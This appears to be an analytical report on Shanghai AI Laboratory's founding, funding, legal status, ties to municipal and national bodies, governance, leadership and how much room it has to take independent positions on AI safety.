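# Shanghai AI Laboratory: institutional status, funding, state ties and room for independent safety positions

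## The laboratory's founding and the public bodies behind it

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室, or SHLAB) is a state-funded research institution in Shanghai. Its researchers build the Intern family of AI models, and some also study the risks of advanced AI. For example, they have published tests of whether a model will help a user make a biological weapon. The city government unveiled the laboratory and helps pay for it, so its work on risk raises the question of how far a state-funded AI developer can reach and publish its own views on the dangers of AI. That question is hard to settle from outside China.

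Gong Zheng, then Shanghai's acting mayor, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the last day of that year's World AI Conference. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He Wei, 2020), a China Daily article, describes several other events at the same ceremony. Companies and investors signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, including eight investment-fund projects and 36 industrial projects from firms such as Baidu and Huawei. The city also launched an industry association, the Baiyulan Open AI Lab and an "empowerment center" in the Zhangjiang technology district. Officials published a third list of settings where they wanted companies to apply AI, covering seven sectors from manufacturing to shopping districts.

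*智联世界 共同家园* (易 and 马, 2020), published the next day in the city's evening paper, Xinmin, mentions the laboratory in half a sentence. It gives Gong's Party title, deputy secretary of the municipal committee, before the mayoral title. The press coverage establishes little beyond a date and a sponsor, and neither report of the ceremony gives a budget, a director or a list of founders for the laboratory.

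The laboratory later stated two aims on its "About" page: to support China's AI industry, and to be a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies" (quoted in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the US and British AI safety institutes). A recruiting text in China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* has a similar vision and places the laboratory among "national-level" new-type research institutes (a Chinese policy category for research bodies with mixed funding and flexible hiring). Tang Xiao'ou, then its director, used the phrase "new national research institution" in a September 2021 speech published by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, CUHK (2021). On the website of its joint institute with the laboratory, CUHK goes further and says the aim is to become the core strategic force for national AI research.

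None of these statements mentions safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus, but still ranks it among the most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes. The laboratory and its director call it "national" themselves, and the word does not establish its legal status.

### Why Shanghai wanted a laboratory

Shanghai's AI policy goes back to 2017, but the plan that led most directly to the laboratory dates from 31 August 2019. According to Xinhua's *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019), the goal was to make Shanghai an "AI highland" by 2021, and the city would cover 30 percent of the investment in key projects, up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) each. Shine's *Shanghai announces new blueprint to support AI development* (2019) reports that officials wanted 200,000 AI workers by 2021, double the number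 at the time, and a fund that would start at about 10 billion yuan and grow to 100 billion. They also wanted new platforms and laboratories that would bring together academic organizations and firms.

Three days earlier, Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary and its most senior official, had told an expert meeting that Shanghai needed to create first-mover advantages, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019). Neither news account of the 2019 plan names Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it is an inference, though an easy one, that the laboratory grew out of the line about joint laboratories.

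The target had changed by the July 2020 conference, where Chen Mingbo, a deputy secretary-general of the municipal government, said the city's AI would reach a world-leading level by 2025 (He Qi, 2020, *Development of Shanghai's AI industry to become world leading by 2025*). *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2020) summarizes Li Qiang's opening speech, in which he presented Shanghai as the link between China's domestic economy and the world's and described AI as an important vehicle for scientific cooperation.

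Two plans from 2021 give fuller reasons. One covers all of the city's science and technology for 2021 to 2025, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a translation as *Shanghai Municipal "14th Five-Year" Plan* (2021). The planners named two major risks, the pandemic and rivalry between the great powers, and concluded that Shanghai urgently needed to become self-reliant in technology. They acknowledged that the city was weak in high-level innovation and had persistent shortcomings in basic science, core technologies and software. One of their remedies was to build up research institutions, with national laboratories at the head.

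The other plan is specific to AI. In Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021), dated 27 December 2021, officials counted 1,149 key AI companies in the city at the end of 2020. They then listed what the city lacked:

- original results that could compete internationally
- AI applications that went deep into the core business of traditional industries
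- laws, standards and supervision for AI
- top talent with worldwide influence

The commission listed Shanghai AI Laboratory first under national-level innovation platforms. It wanted to speed up the laboratory's construction, draw on resources from around the world and get universities, institutes and companies to invest more.

Together, the plans suggest that officials wanted a publicly funded laboratory to hire the scientists Shanghai was short of, because the city had plenty of AI companies but too little original research. The AI plan came out 17 months after the laboratory was unveiled in July 2020, so it is good evidence of what officials wanted from the laboratory once it existed, but weaker evidence of what they had in mind at the start.

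In the AI plan's passage on governance, the commission called for research on ethics and safety risks. It also wanted Shanghai to join the international system of AI governance, tell "China's story" about AI well and build soft power. The city therefore had an interest in work on AI risk before the laboratory was known for any, partly for reputational reasons. A laboratory that speaks abroad about AI risk serves that interest as long as what it says reflects well on China.

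### Early partners

The sources on the laboratory's first two years show which institutions were its partners, but not that they founded it. The earliest firmly dated partnership is with CUHK, whose vice-chancellor, Rocky Tuan, signed a strategic collaboration agreement with Tang on 6 January 2021, according to the university. The two institutions opened a joint research institute that September. Zhang Quan, the head of Shanghai's science commission, spoke at the ceremony, and an official from the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong attended. Tang said there that the laboratory was also setting up innovation centers with leading universities in Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities.

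Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the computer-vision company SenseTime developed the first INTERN model with the laboratory in 2021, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform*.

SenseTime and the laboratory shared people as well as projects. Tang had founded the company. Lin Dahua works on AI infrastructure and large models at SenseTime. He has also directed the CUHK joint institute since April 2021 and been a leading scientist at the laboratory since that November. The US government has sanctioned SenseTime over its role in surveillance in Xinjiang, so foreign institutions have a practical reason to care about the overlap. It is unclear whether SenseTime also funded the laboratory or had any formal role in founding it.

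### The public bodies

Shanghai's municipal government has the rank of a province. Two of its departments come up repeatedly in the laboratory's history. The Science and Technology Commission handles research policy. The Commission of Economy and Informatization handles industrial policy and wrote the AI plan of December 2021.

Four national bodies also matter. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by the policy analyst Matt Sheehan, is a convenient guide to them. It came after Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI.

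The Ministry of Science and Technology led the national AI plan of 2017. It now advises the top leadership on science strategy and funds major national projects. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology.

After ChatGPT appeared, China's leadership gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national economic planner, the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role, and Sheehan is unsure how well the coordination works.

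The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads on industrial uses of AI. Its subordinate institutes also do much of the technical work on standards and testing that AI regulation needs.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. It set up compulsory registration and testing of models before release, at first mainly to control political content. In the past two years or so, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also taken up other risks, including loss of human control over AI. Developers that want to offer a model to the Chinese public have to deal with the CAC, whoever funds them.

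Sheehan adds that real political power lies with the Party, which acts through direct reporting lines and through committees inside state organizations.

The ministries have all been active in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), which carries an article from the state magazine Outlook Weekly, lists the NDRC as a co-host of the World AI Conference. The industry ministry supported a pilot zone for AI applications in the Pudong district, and the science ministry supported a national pilot zone for AI development. These activities don't make any ministry the laboratory's parent body. In Sheehan's account, the nearest thing to an organizational tie between a ministry and the laboratory is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes the laboratory. CnAISDA is formally outside the government, but people told Sheehan that it sits under the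 NDRC.

### Institutions with similar names

At least three other Shanghai institutions are easy to confuse with the laboratory. The easiest to confuse is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (上海人工智能研究院, or SAIRI), which works mainly on bringing AI into industry. Sources disagree about who founded it. South-South Galaxy's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Minhang District government, the state-owned Lingang Group and SenseTime. UNIDO's *Yijing Wang*, a speaker profile from the UN's industrial development agency, lists the municipal government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and dates the founding to 2019. In either account, SAIRI is older than the laboratory and separate from it. Reports about Western universities' research ties in Shanghai often concern SAIRI rather than the laboratory.

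Even state media confuse the Laboratory with the Research Institute. The Outlook Weekly article describes the AGI4S Qomolangma Plan, a 2026 program to open up computing power, data and models for scientific research. Its opening summary credits the program to the Research Institute, but the body of the text credits the Laboratory. The Laboratory is more likely the owner, since the article then describes the Laboratory's work on energy storage and other sciences.

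The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science (上海科学智能研究院) works in the same field as that program, which adds to the confusion. The municipal government and Fudan University established it in 2023, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). It builds specialized models for weather, materials and drug design.

The Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院) mainly trains students, with backing from the Ministry of Education and the city. *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that by September 2025 it had picked more than 800 students from over 3,300 applicants, and that its leaders hoped to produce start-ups as well as research. The institute is less clearly separate from the laboratory, because Qiao Yu, whom *Young minds, bold dreams* (Yang, 2025) quotes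 as the institute's vice dean, has also represented the laboratory on a national expert committee on AI security. The city gave the institute full autonomy over how it spends its funds. This shows that Shanghai's officials will loosen financial control over a research body when they see a reason to, but it is not evidence about the laboratory's own terms.

### Turning points

- August 2019: Shanghai publishes its plan to become an AI "highland".
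- 11 July 2020: Gong Zheng unveils the laboratory.
- 2021: The laboratory and its partners develop the first INTERN model. In December the economy commission puts the laboratory into its five-year AI plan.
- October 2023: The China Cyberspace Security Association sets up its expert committee on AI security and governance, with Qiao Yu, for the laboratory, as one of two vice-chairs.
- Late 2023: Tang Xiao'ou dies.
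- July 2024: Zhou Bowen, a former IBM researcher, becomes director. The laboratory and the municipal government announce a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory.
- February 2025: CnAISDA launches at the Paris AI summit, with the laboratory among its members.
- April 2025: Xi Jinping visits Shanghai and urges the city to take the lead in both the development and the governance of AI.
- 26 July 2025: Zhou holds a public dialogue with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at the World AI Conference, an event covered in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025).
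- 2026: Shanghai opens up resources for AI in science through the Qomolangma Plan.

In an inaugural speech at the 2024 World AI Conference, Zhou called for shifting AI investment toward safety, according to the *Profile* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. The city and national ministries host that conference. The speech could mean that the laboratory's director is free to say what he thinks about risk, or only that he and his sponsors agreed on this point. It is harder to tell how free the laboratory would be to speak about risk if they disagreed.

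## Institutional status: new-type research institution, public institution or national laboratory

A Chinese research body can be a new-type research institution, a public institution and a national laboratory at the same time, because the three terms answer different questions:

- New-type research institution (新型研发机构) is a policy category. Research bodies that belong to it qualify for certain kinds of support.
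- Public institution (事业单位) is a legal form, as "company" is. Most Chinese universities and public hospitals have it.
- National laboratory (国家实验室) is a rank, the highest in the state's laboratory system. A body with this rank still needs some legal form in order to employ people and sign contracts.

Judging by its own descriptions, Shanghai AI Laboratory fits the policy category of new-type research institution well. Its legal form is unclear, and the claim that it is a national laboratory rests on unofficial sources.

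### New-type research institutions

The category began as a local experiment in Guangdong province. In 1995 the city of Shenzhen, which had many factories but little scientific research, founded an applied research institute with Tsinghua University in Beijing (Conlé 2024, *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*). Other cities copied the idea. By June 2023 Guangdong's authorities recognized 277 such bodies. Local governments typically set them up with a university, a company or a team of entrepreneurs.

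National guidance followed in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019). The ministry qualified its main requirements with "in general" or "in principle" and let local governments adapt them. A new-type institution should have:

- independent legal personality and sound internal controls
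- research, technology transfer or research services as its main activity
- the facilities it needs for that work
- a capable and fairly stable research team
- fairly stable income, for example from its funders, technology contracts, government purchases and research projects

A new-type research institution can register as a public institution, a private non-profit or a company. CSET, which translated the document, introduces these institutions as "not state-run". That is too strong, because the translator's note describes public institutions as organizations that government departments create and lead.

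The ministry also set out a standard form of governance. A council or board of directors selects the head, amends the charter, and reviews the institution's plans, budget and pay. Its members are funders, outside experts and representatives of the institution. The head runs the research and daily business, usually acts as the legal representative, and answers to the council. A separate committee advises on strategy, major scientific questions and research ethics. The category alone doesn't show whether Shanghai AI Laboratory's own council works this way.

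New-type research institutions are, on paper, fairly free. The ministry wants them to choose their own research topics, reorganize their teams as needed, recruit openly and pay market wages, but it wants each to have a Party organization that will "strengthen political guidance". Whoever founds an institution is responsible for it and can dissolve it. The supervising body or funder is supposed to keep the institution focused on research and stop it from expanding into other fields. On a plain reading, research on AI risk falls well within these limits, though a public campaign for stricter AI laws might not.

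Funders can also steer an institution without giving it orders. Conlé describes a system of "innovation platforms" in Guangdong, such as government-funded laboratories and engineering centers, which new-type institutions set up with local governments. In return for preferential access to public resources, the institutions give the governments influence over their priorities. Even new-type institutions that are public institutions have no guaranteed state funding there, so they have good reason to want the platforms. Shanghai's rules make it reasonable to infer that the city works in a similar way.

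The ministry encourages but does not require these institutions to publish annual reports and important decisions. This may partly explain why so little is public about Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Shanghai's rules

Shanghai had no general policy for new-type research institutions when it unveiled the laboratory in 2020, as an official from the city's science commission acknowledged in Ge Junjun's *探索负面清单式经费管理，上海推动新型研发机构高质量发展* (2023), a report for People's Daily Online. The city had solved some of these institutions' problems case by case, through special arrangements that it had not yet turned into regular rules. The laboratory's founding terms may well be one of those arrangements. If so, its actual terms could differ from the later rules, which show what the city now considers normal.

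The general offices of the city's Party committee and government issued the first such policy in May 2023. It distinguishes new-type institutions with strategic tasks, which government departments plan and set up, from those created by founders outside the government. Shanghai AI Laboratory is almost certainly in the strategic group, because the mayor's office launched it and city planners gave it a leading role.

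Under the policy, as Ge describes it, a strategic institution can sign a contract that fixes its tasks and budget, then spend the money on anything outside a "negative list" of prohibited uses. Officials evaluate its results over the medium and long term, and use the evaluation to decide its funding, judge its head's performance and determine whether it should continue to exist. The reporter also mentions a requirement to set up a Party organisation and a preference for a head who works under a council, both in line with the 2019 opinions.

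Chen and Sun, reporting on the same policy for the Shanghai news site Kankanews, quote a think-tank researcher, Xia Ji, who described the new-type institution as having "four unlikenesses" (四不像), meaning that it resembles a university, a research institute, a company and a public institution without fully being any of them. Xia saw this as a source of flexibility. It also makes these institutions harder for outsiders to understand.

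More detailed rules began with trial measures on registration and evaluation, which applied from November 2023 to October 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures for filing and performance evaluation of new-type R&D institutions in Shanghai* (2025). The city's science commission and finance bureau then issued *上海市新型研发机构备案与绩效评价管理办法* (2025) on 12 December 2025, which applies from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2030.

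Under the December rules, a new-type institution must have public research as its core business. It can be a company, a private non-profit or a special kind of public institution. The state does not assign this kind of public institution an administrative rank, approve a staffing quota for it, or limit its job structure or total wage bill. Officials call these exemptions the "three nots" (三不), and they allow the institution to pay a star researcher far more than an ordinary public institution could.

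Strategic institutions join the register directly once the science commission has assessed and approved them. Others must apply through their district and have at least 20 research staff, ten of them full-time. They also need equipment that originally cost at least 1 million yuan and at least 300 square meters of premises. Their research spending must reach 5 million yuan a year or 20 percent of main business revenue. An institution without revenue must put at least half of its spending into research.

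Registered institutions can then enter an annual ranking for subsidies, but those with task-based budgets or other stable funding do not take part. Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably one of them, so the ranking, which is the most detailed part of the rules, probably has little bearing on it. At most 10 percent of ranked institutions get an A, 15 percent a B and 20 percent a C, and the rest get no subsidy. An A brings at most 5 million yuan, and no subsidy can exceed a fifth of what the institution spent on research the year before. The evaluators look at research output, talent, technology transfer and services to industry, including work on industry standards, but AI safety is not among the criteria.

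The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission counted 36 registered new-type institutions in its progress report for 2025. The December rules took effect only in 2026, so the city must have registered these bodies earlier, presumably under the trial measures. The number is small next to the 2023 policy's goals for 2025, which were 20 institutions with international influence and 200 from founders outside the government. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an institution can exist without registering.)

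The commission named ten institutions as examples, including the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and the Tsung-Dao Lee Institute, a physics institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory is not among them, but this is weak evidence that it is off the register, because the commission did not name the other 26. Officials may also count the laboratory elsewhere in their system, for example with the national laboratories.

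### The laboratory's legal person

The laboratory generally uses its own name in public, even in official business. In April 2025 it and the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, a city department, jointly issued a call for research proposals, *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). The call invites organizations in Shanghai to apply for fixed grants for basic research on large AI models, such as robots that learn skills by exploring their surroundings and models that keep improving as conditions change. One of its stated purposes is to make better use of the laboratory as an innovation platform. The commission therefore treats the laboratory as a partner in setting research topics for others, but this does not establish the laboratory's legal status.

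A better clue is a July 2024 list of the organizations drafting a guide to safety evaluation for multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text), which includes the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center (上海人工智能创新中心). *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024, identifies this center as Shanghai AI Laboratory. The list gives SenseTime under the name of its Shanghai-registered subsidiary, which suggests that the drafters used registered legal names. If so, the Innovation Center is the laboratory's legal person, and "Shanghai AI Laboratory" is its working name. Chinese public bodies often use two names in this way. The center could also be a separate body that signs documents on the laboratory's behalf.

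It is unclear who sponsors the Innovation Center and which legal form it has. Its name is weak evidence of the form, because the science commission's examples of new-type institutions include another "innovation center", for synthetic biology, and the city's rules let such institutions take any of the three forms.

The laboratory seems most likely to be a "three nots" public institution. The city wanted a research body that could compete for well-known scientists, and this form combines government sponsorship with freedom to set pay. The main alternative is a private non-profit, a form that the science ministry specifically encouraged in 2019 and that could still receive public money. The rules also allow a company, but that seems less likely because the laboratory's stated aims are original research and support for a whole industry.

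Registration papers would show the Innovation Center's legal form. The *Institution Legal Person Certificate* of ShanghaiTech University, a public institution in the same city, lists the institution's purpose, address, legal representative and source of funds. According to a note on the certificate, the university must also file an annual report by the end of March and disclose it on the registration authority's website. If the Innovation Center is a public institution, it should have a similar certificate and file similar reports. Its 18-character social credit code alone would identify its form, because these codes start with 12 for public institutions, 52 for private non-profits and 91 for companies.

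The laboratory's independence depends less on its legal form than on who sponsors it, which is unknown. Under the 2019 opinions, the organization that establishes a new-type institution can dissolve it whatever its legal form. As sponsor, the science commission, for example, would judge the laboratory on its research, while the economy commission would have more reason to care about its value to companies.

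### The claim of national status

China's Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised in 2021, provides for national laboratories in major fields that affect national security or the economy and society as a whole. These lead the laboratory system and rank far above state key laboratories (全国重点实验室), which have a supporting role and an easily confused English name. Shanghai hosts dozens of state key laboratories but only a few national laboratories.

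The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission counted three national laboratories in the city, plus two local bases of national laboratories from elsewhere, in its reports for both 2024 and 2025. It named none of them, so Shanghai AI Laboratory's absence from these passages is not evidence that it lacks the rank.

In the 2025 report, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission says the national laboratories have led the creation of alliances in brain-computer interfaces, new drugs and AI for science. Shanghai AI Laboratory works on AI for science, so it or a close partner could be behind that alliance. But other institutions in the city work in the same field, and a laboratory with a different specialty could have taken the lead, so this is weak circumstantial evidence.

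The city's role is also consistent with national rank. The commission describes "entrusted management" (委托管理) of the national laboratories, meaning that the city handles some of their administration for the central government. The city also provides matching funds, permanent buildings and help for staff with housing and schools. A national laboratory in Shanghai would therefore have close ties to the city and receive money from it, much as Shanghai AI Laboratory does.

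In 2024, IAPS found only unofficial sources that directly addressed whether the laboratory is a national laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a WeChat article from May of that year, whose title translates as "China's National-Team Forces in the AI Field". IAPS treated city funding as established and wrote that the laboratory might also receive national money, especially if it were a national laboratory.

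Shanghai's 2021 AI plan calls the laboratory "national-level", which is close to the formal title of national laboratory but looser. Officials could have chosen the term because of the laboratory's ambitions or its role in national projects, so the plan does not confirm that it holds the formal title. But because the plan is a government document, it is better evidence of the laboratory's high standing than anything on WeChat.

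Unofficial sources describe Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室) as the national laboratory for AI. If they are right, the national rank belongs to Pujiang Laboratory, which could be another name for Shanghai AI Laboratory or a separate organization that shares some people and projects with it.

The evidence on how Pujiang Laboratory relates to Shanghai AI Laboratory is thin. IAPS calls the two "closely associated" in a footnote about a slide that Qiao Yu, an assistant director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, showed at the 2024 World AI Conference. The slide mentioned a "Pu'an" platform for testing large models. IAPS suggested that "Pu" might refer to Pujiang, or might be a typo or pun on the Chinese word for dandelion (*pugongying*), the name of Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance platform. The slide would prove little even if "Pu" did refer to Pujiang, because the character is common in Shanghai names.

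A shared director, address or registered legal person would be much stronger evidence of a link, but it is unclear whether any of these exist. The laboratory plausibly belongs to the national system in some way, since both the unofficial sources and the city's use of "national-level" suggest this, but an argument about its independence should not depend on it. Central officials probably have a direct say in the laboratory's missions if it has national rank; otherwise, their influence would have to come through the city, regulation or individual projects.

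### Which ministries back the laboratory

The documented backers are all municipal. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* bases its account of city funding on a 2021 notice about Shanghai's plan for AI algorithms. Four city commissions issued the notice jointly: economy and informatization, development and reform, education, and science. Their names are similar to those of national ministries, so readers could mistake the city's development and reform commission for the NDRC.

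No national ministry has a documented role as the laboratory's sponsor, founder or regular funder. Apart from its indirect tie to the NDRC through CnAISDA, it does work with several national bodies:

- The laboratory leads a working group on safety evaluation under the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body that the CAC manages. Members include Huawei, Tencent and Tsinghua University.
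- A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the guide on multimodal models. The proposal for the guide came from Shanghai's own cyberspace administration.
- In July 2023 Qiao became the leader of a group on large models within the national organization for AI standards.

These ties give the laboratory influence over technical rules and regular contact with regulators. Several private companies have the same kind of ties, so the ties are poor evidence of sponsorship.

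Project money would not prove sponsorship either. The 2019 opinions let new-type institutions apply for national research programs on the same terms as other applicants. They also encourage local governments to support these institutions with central government funds for local science, so some of the laboratory's city funding could have come from the central government without any ministry choosing to back the laboratory.

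### Beijing and Shenzhen

China has two other state-backed AI laboratories of similar standing, and their status is only slightly clearer than Shanghai AI Laboratory's. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which IAPS describes as government-backed, develops large models and hosts international meetings on AI safety. Its legal form is also unclear, but it appears in the national database of standards under its own Chinese name. Its public and legal names therefore seem to be the same, which makes it easier to trace than the Shanghai laboratory.

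Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen supplies computing power to researchers in many fields and trained people in cyber defense and attack well before the current wave of large models. Its documented backers are the governments of Shenzhen and Guangdong, according to work by the analysts Rebecca Arcesati and Jeffrey Ding that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites. As with Shanghai AI Laboratory, unofficial sources call it a national laboratory. IAPS cites the same WeChat article for both claims, so both depend partly on that article's accuracy.

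Peng Cheng differs most from the other two in its military ties, which include a formal collaboration with the National University of Defense Technology. IAPS therefore considered it less suitable for foreign partnerships. Its formal status had little to do with that judgment, and a laboratory with any of the three legal forms could have signed the same agreement.

Peng Cheng's case also suggests that an institution's status is not a reliable guide to its safety views. Its director, Gao Wen, published recommendations in a Party newspaper for keeping humans in control of AI. Gao and Huang Tiejun of BAAI also helped write a 2021 paper on how highly capable AI might escape human control. Peng Cheng's close links to the state, and even to the military, did not stop Gao from discussing extreme risks. However, a Party newspaper would probably not have printed the recommendations if the subject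 had been unwelcome, so we can't infer from this example what happens when a director and the authorities disagree.

### What each status changes

The table compares an ordinary public institution with the two kinds of body that Shanghai AI Laboratory is most likely to be. The entries describe official policy, which may differ from practice.

| Status | Hiring | Spending | Research agenda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
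| Ordinary public institution | Staffing quota, with limits on posts and total pay | Full or partial state funding in most cases | Under the lead of the government department that created it |
| New-type institution with strategic tasks | Open recruitment at market pay, with no quota | Budget by contract, free use outside a negative list | Own choice of topics, within tasks agreed with the government |
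| National laboratory in Shanghai | City help with recruitment, residence permits and housing | Stable funds, with wide freedom over their use | Major projects that serve national strategy |

The new-type category helps most with hiring. A laboratory that can ignore staffing quotas and pay scales can recruit from companies and abroad, and it can open a safety team without first asking for approved posts. Leaders can also close such a team more easily, because its members lack the job security of a quota post.

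Control over spending has loosened for both new-type institutions and national laboratories. In its report for 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission describes stable support for three to five years, with a budget and a negative list, for new-type institutions that work on assigned tasks. Its report for 2024 had already mentioned long-cycle funding for strategic institutions. The city's national laboratories have tried a similar lump-sum system. Under these terms, a director could move money into safety research without asking permission each time, as long as the agreed tasks still got done.

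Control over the research agenda has loosened least. The 2019 opinions let new-type institutions choose their own topics, but a strategic one must choose within the terms of a contract, and officials later judge it against those terms. For Shanghai AI Laboratory, the wording of that contract, if there is one, probably matters more than any of the three labels. A contract that listed research on AI risk as a task would protect the work for several years. If it listed only models and scientific results, safety researchers would depend on the director's goodwill, and the director would have to justify the time and computing power they used.

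## Who governs the laboratory: council, directors and Party organisation

Safety researchers who depend on the director's goodwill also depend on whoever can overrule or replace the director. It helps to separate three powers:

- Setting strategy and appointing leaders. A council normally does this at a new-type research institution, but it is unclear who does it at Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- Running the institution day to day. Zhou Bowen does this as director.
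- Choosing research projects. According to Zhou, committees put forward by young researchers share in these decisions.

### The council and the choice of director

It is unclear whether the laboratory has a council. The best guess is that it does, because national and city policy both favor that model. No list of members has turned up, though the laboratory may well publish one. If there is a council, city officials probably hold some of the seats because the city funds the laboratory.

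It is also unclear which body chose either of the laboratory's two known directors. A council's formal power to appoint might be limited in practice, because the Communist Party controls senior appointments across China's state sector under the principle that "the Party manages cadres" (党管干部). A council can end up confirming a choice that Party officials have already made. Which level of the Party handles an appointment usually depends on the rank of the post. If the laboratory is a "three nots" public institution, it has no administrative rank, so an outsider can't tell from the general rules whether the city, one of its departments or Beijing makes the decision.

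City leaders set strategy for new-type institutions as a category. On 23 June 2026 Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, visited the city's science commission and called for these institutions to have clear strategic positions and specific tasks (张, 2026, *在推动上海（长三角）国际科创中心建设中冲在前打头阵*). Chen also wanted project managers to handle the choice of topics, staff and resources together, to keep research oriented towards industry throughout. The article does not mention Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Chen's request suggests that some institutions lacked clear tasks, so some directors have probably had more latitude than the 2023 policy intended. If Zhou is one of them, that latitude may be shrinking.

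### The Party organisation

The laboratory almost certainly has a Party organisation, because both the national opinions and the city's policy call for one. We found neither the name of its secretary nor a statement of its duties. We can attribute only one duty to it with some confidence, the general one in the 2019 opinions to strengthen political guidance.

The role of Party organisations varies widely among Chinese institutions. At public universities, the Party committee formally leads the institution and the president works under it. At a small institute, the Party organisation may be a branch that mostly recruits members and holds study sessions. The laboratory trains large models and works with regulators, so its Party organisation is probably more than a formality, but it is unclear whether major decisions must go through it.

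Zhou's published biographies mention no Party post, so the Party secretary is probably someone else. This is weak evidence, because academic biographies often omit such posts. If the secretary is someone else, the laboratory has a second senior figure with a say in its direction.

Zhou's dealings with the city's Party leaders are better documented. On 25 August 2026 Zhou lectured at a study session of the Shanghai Party committee, chaired by Chen, according to 第一财经's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026). The subject was how to study and carry out Xi Jinping's statements on AI and make Shanghai a leader in AI development and governance. Zhou assessed where the technology was heading and made suggestions on research, infrastructure, industry, governance and training. Chen then set out the city's priorities, including stronger foundation models, more AI for science, research on key safety technologies,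 regulation graded by type and level of risk, and faster work on testing standards.

The lecture suggests that the city's leaders trust Zhou, and it gave him a chance to argue for safety work to officials who can pay for it. Some of Chen's priorities are close to what a safety researcher would ask for, although it is unclear whether Zhou's advice influenced them. The subject also limited what he could say, because a lecturer whom the Party asks to explain how to carry out Xi's statements can add detail and emphasis but has little room to dispute them.

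### From Tang Xiao'ou to Zhou Bowen

Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, was speaking publicly as the laboratory's director by September 2021, though it is unclear when his appointment began. He held the post until he died of an illness in December 2023.

Sources differ on how long the laboratory then went without a permanent director. A CV on Tsinghua University's page *Bowen Zhou* says Zhou became director and chief scientist on 1 April 2024, which would make the gap between three and four months. MERICS dates the start of Zhou's term to July 2024, which would make it at least six. The difference could be explained if Zhou took over in April and first appeared in public as director at the World AI Conference in July. April is the better date for the appointment because the CV is more precise and its source is probably closer to Zhou.

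It is unclear who ran the laboratory between Tang's death and Zhou taking office, but its safety work continued. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a survey of multimodal models that the laboratory's researchers published during that period, in January 2024, which included tests of whether a model would help someone make dangerous compounds. Two months earlier, under Tang, they had released a safety benchmark for models that handle images. The safety research therefore began before Zhou, the laboratory's best-known voice on AI risk, became director, which is some evidence that the work can survive a change of director.

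Zhou came to the laboratory from industry. His Tsinghua CV places him at IBM from 2003 to 2017, where he rose from research scientist to director and was also chief scientist of the Watson Group, IBM's AI business. He then spent four years at the online retailer JD.com as president of its cloud and AI division and founding dean of its AI research institute. In December 2021 he founded the company Frontis.ai.

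TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, a biography with figures from August 2026, still describes Zhou as the founder of Frontis.ai. It also lists a chair in electronic engineering at Tsinghua and the two posts at the laboratory. It is unclear whether Zhou still owns part of Frontis.ai or works for it.

Both known directors had founded AI companies. This probably makes them a little more independent, because a director with a university chair and a reputation in industry has less to lose from dismissal than a career official. However, companies in China need permits, customers and often state investment, so officials have more leverage over a director who still has a stake in one.

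### Who holds which post in late 2026

Zhou was still director and chief scientist on 12 September 2026, when he spoke at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai (江庆龄, 2026, *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程*). No later report of a change was found.

Zhou also has a title at Pujiang Laboratory, which unofficial sources describe as the national laboratory for AI. In *WAIC大咖说*, an interview for National Business Daily, 黄 (2026) calls Zhou the chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory and doesn't mention Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou announced in the interview that Pujiang would concentrate on AI for research, because research was the next frontier for AI after coding. Speaking as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory in September, Zhou presented much the same idea.

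Staff e-mail addresses also support this. OpenDataLab, a group that builds datasets and document-reading tools, lists seven researchers with posts or consultancies at Shanghai AI Laboratory on its *Faculty & Researchers* page. Six of them have addresses at the domain "pjlab", presumably short for Pujiang Laboratory.

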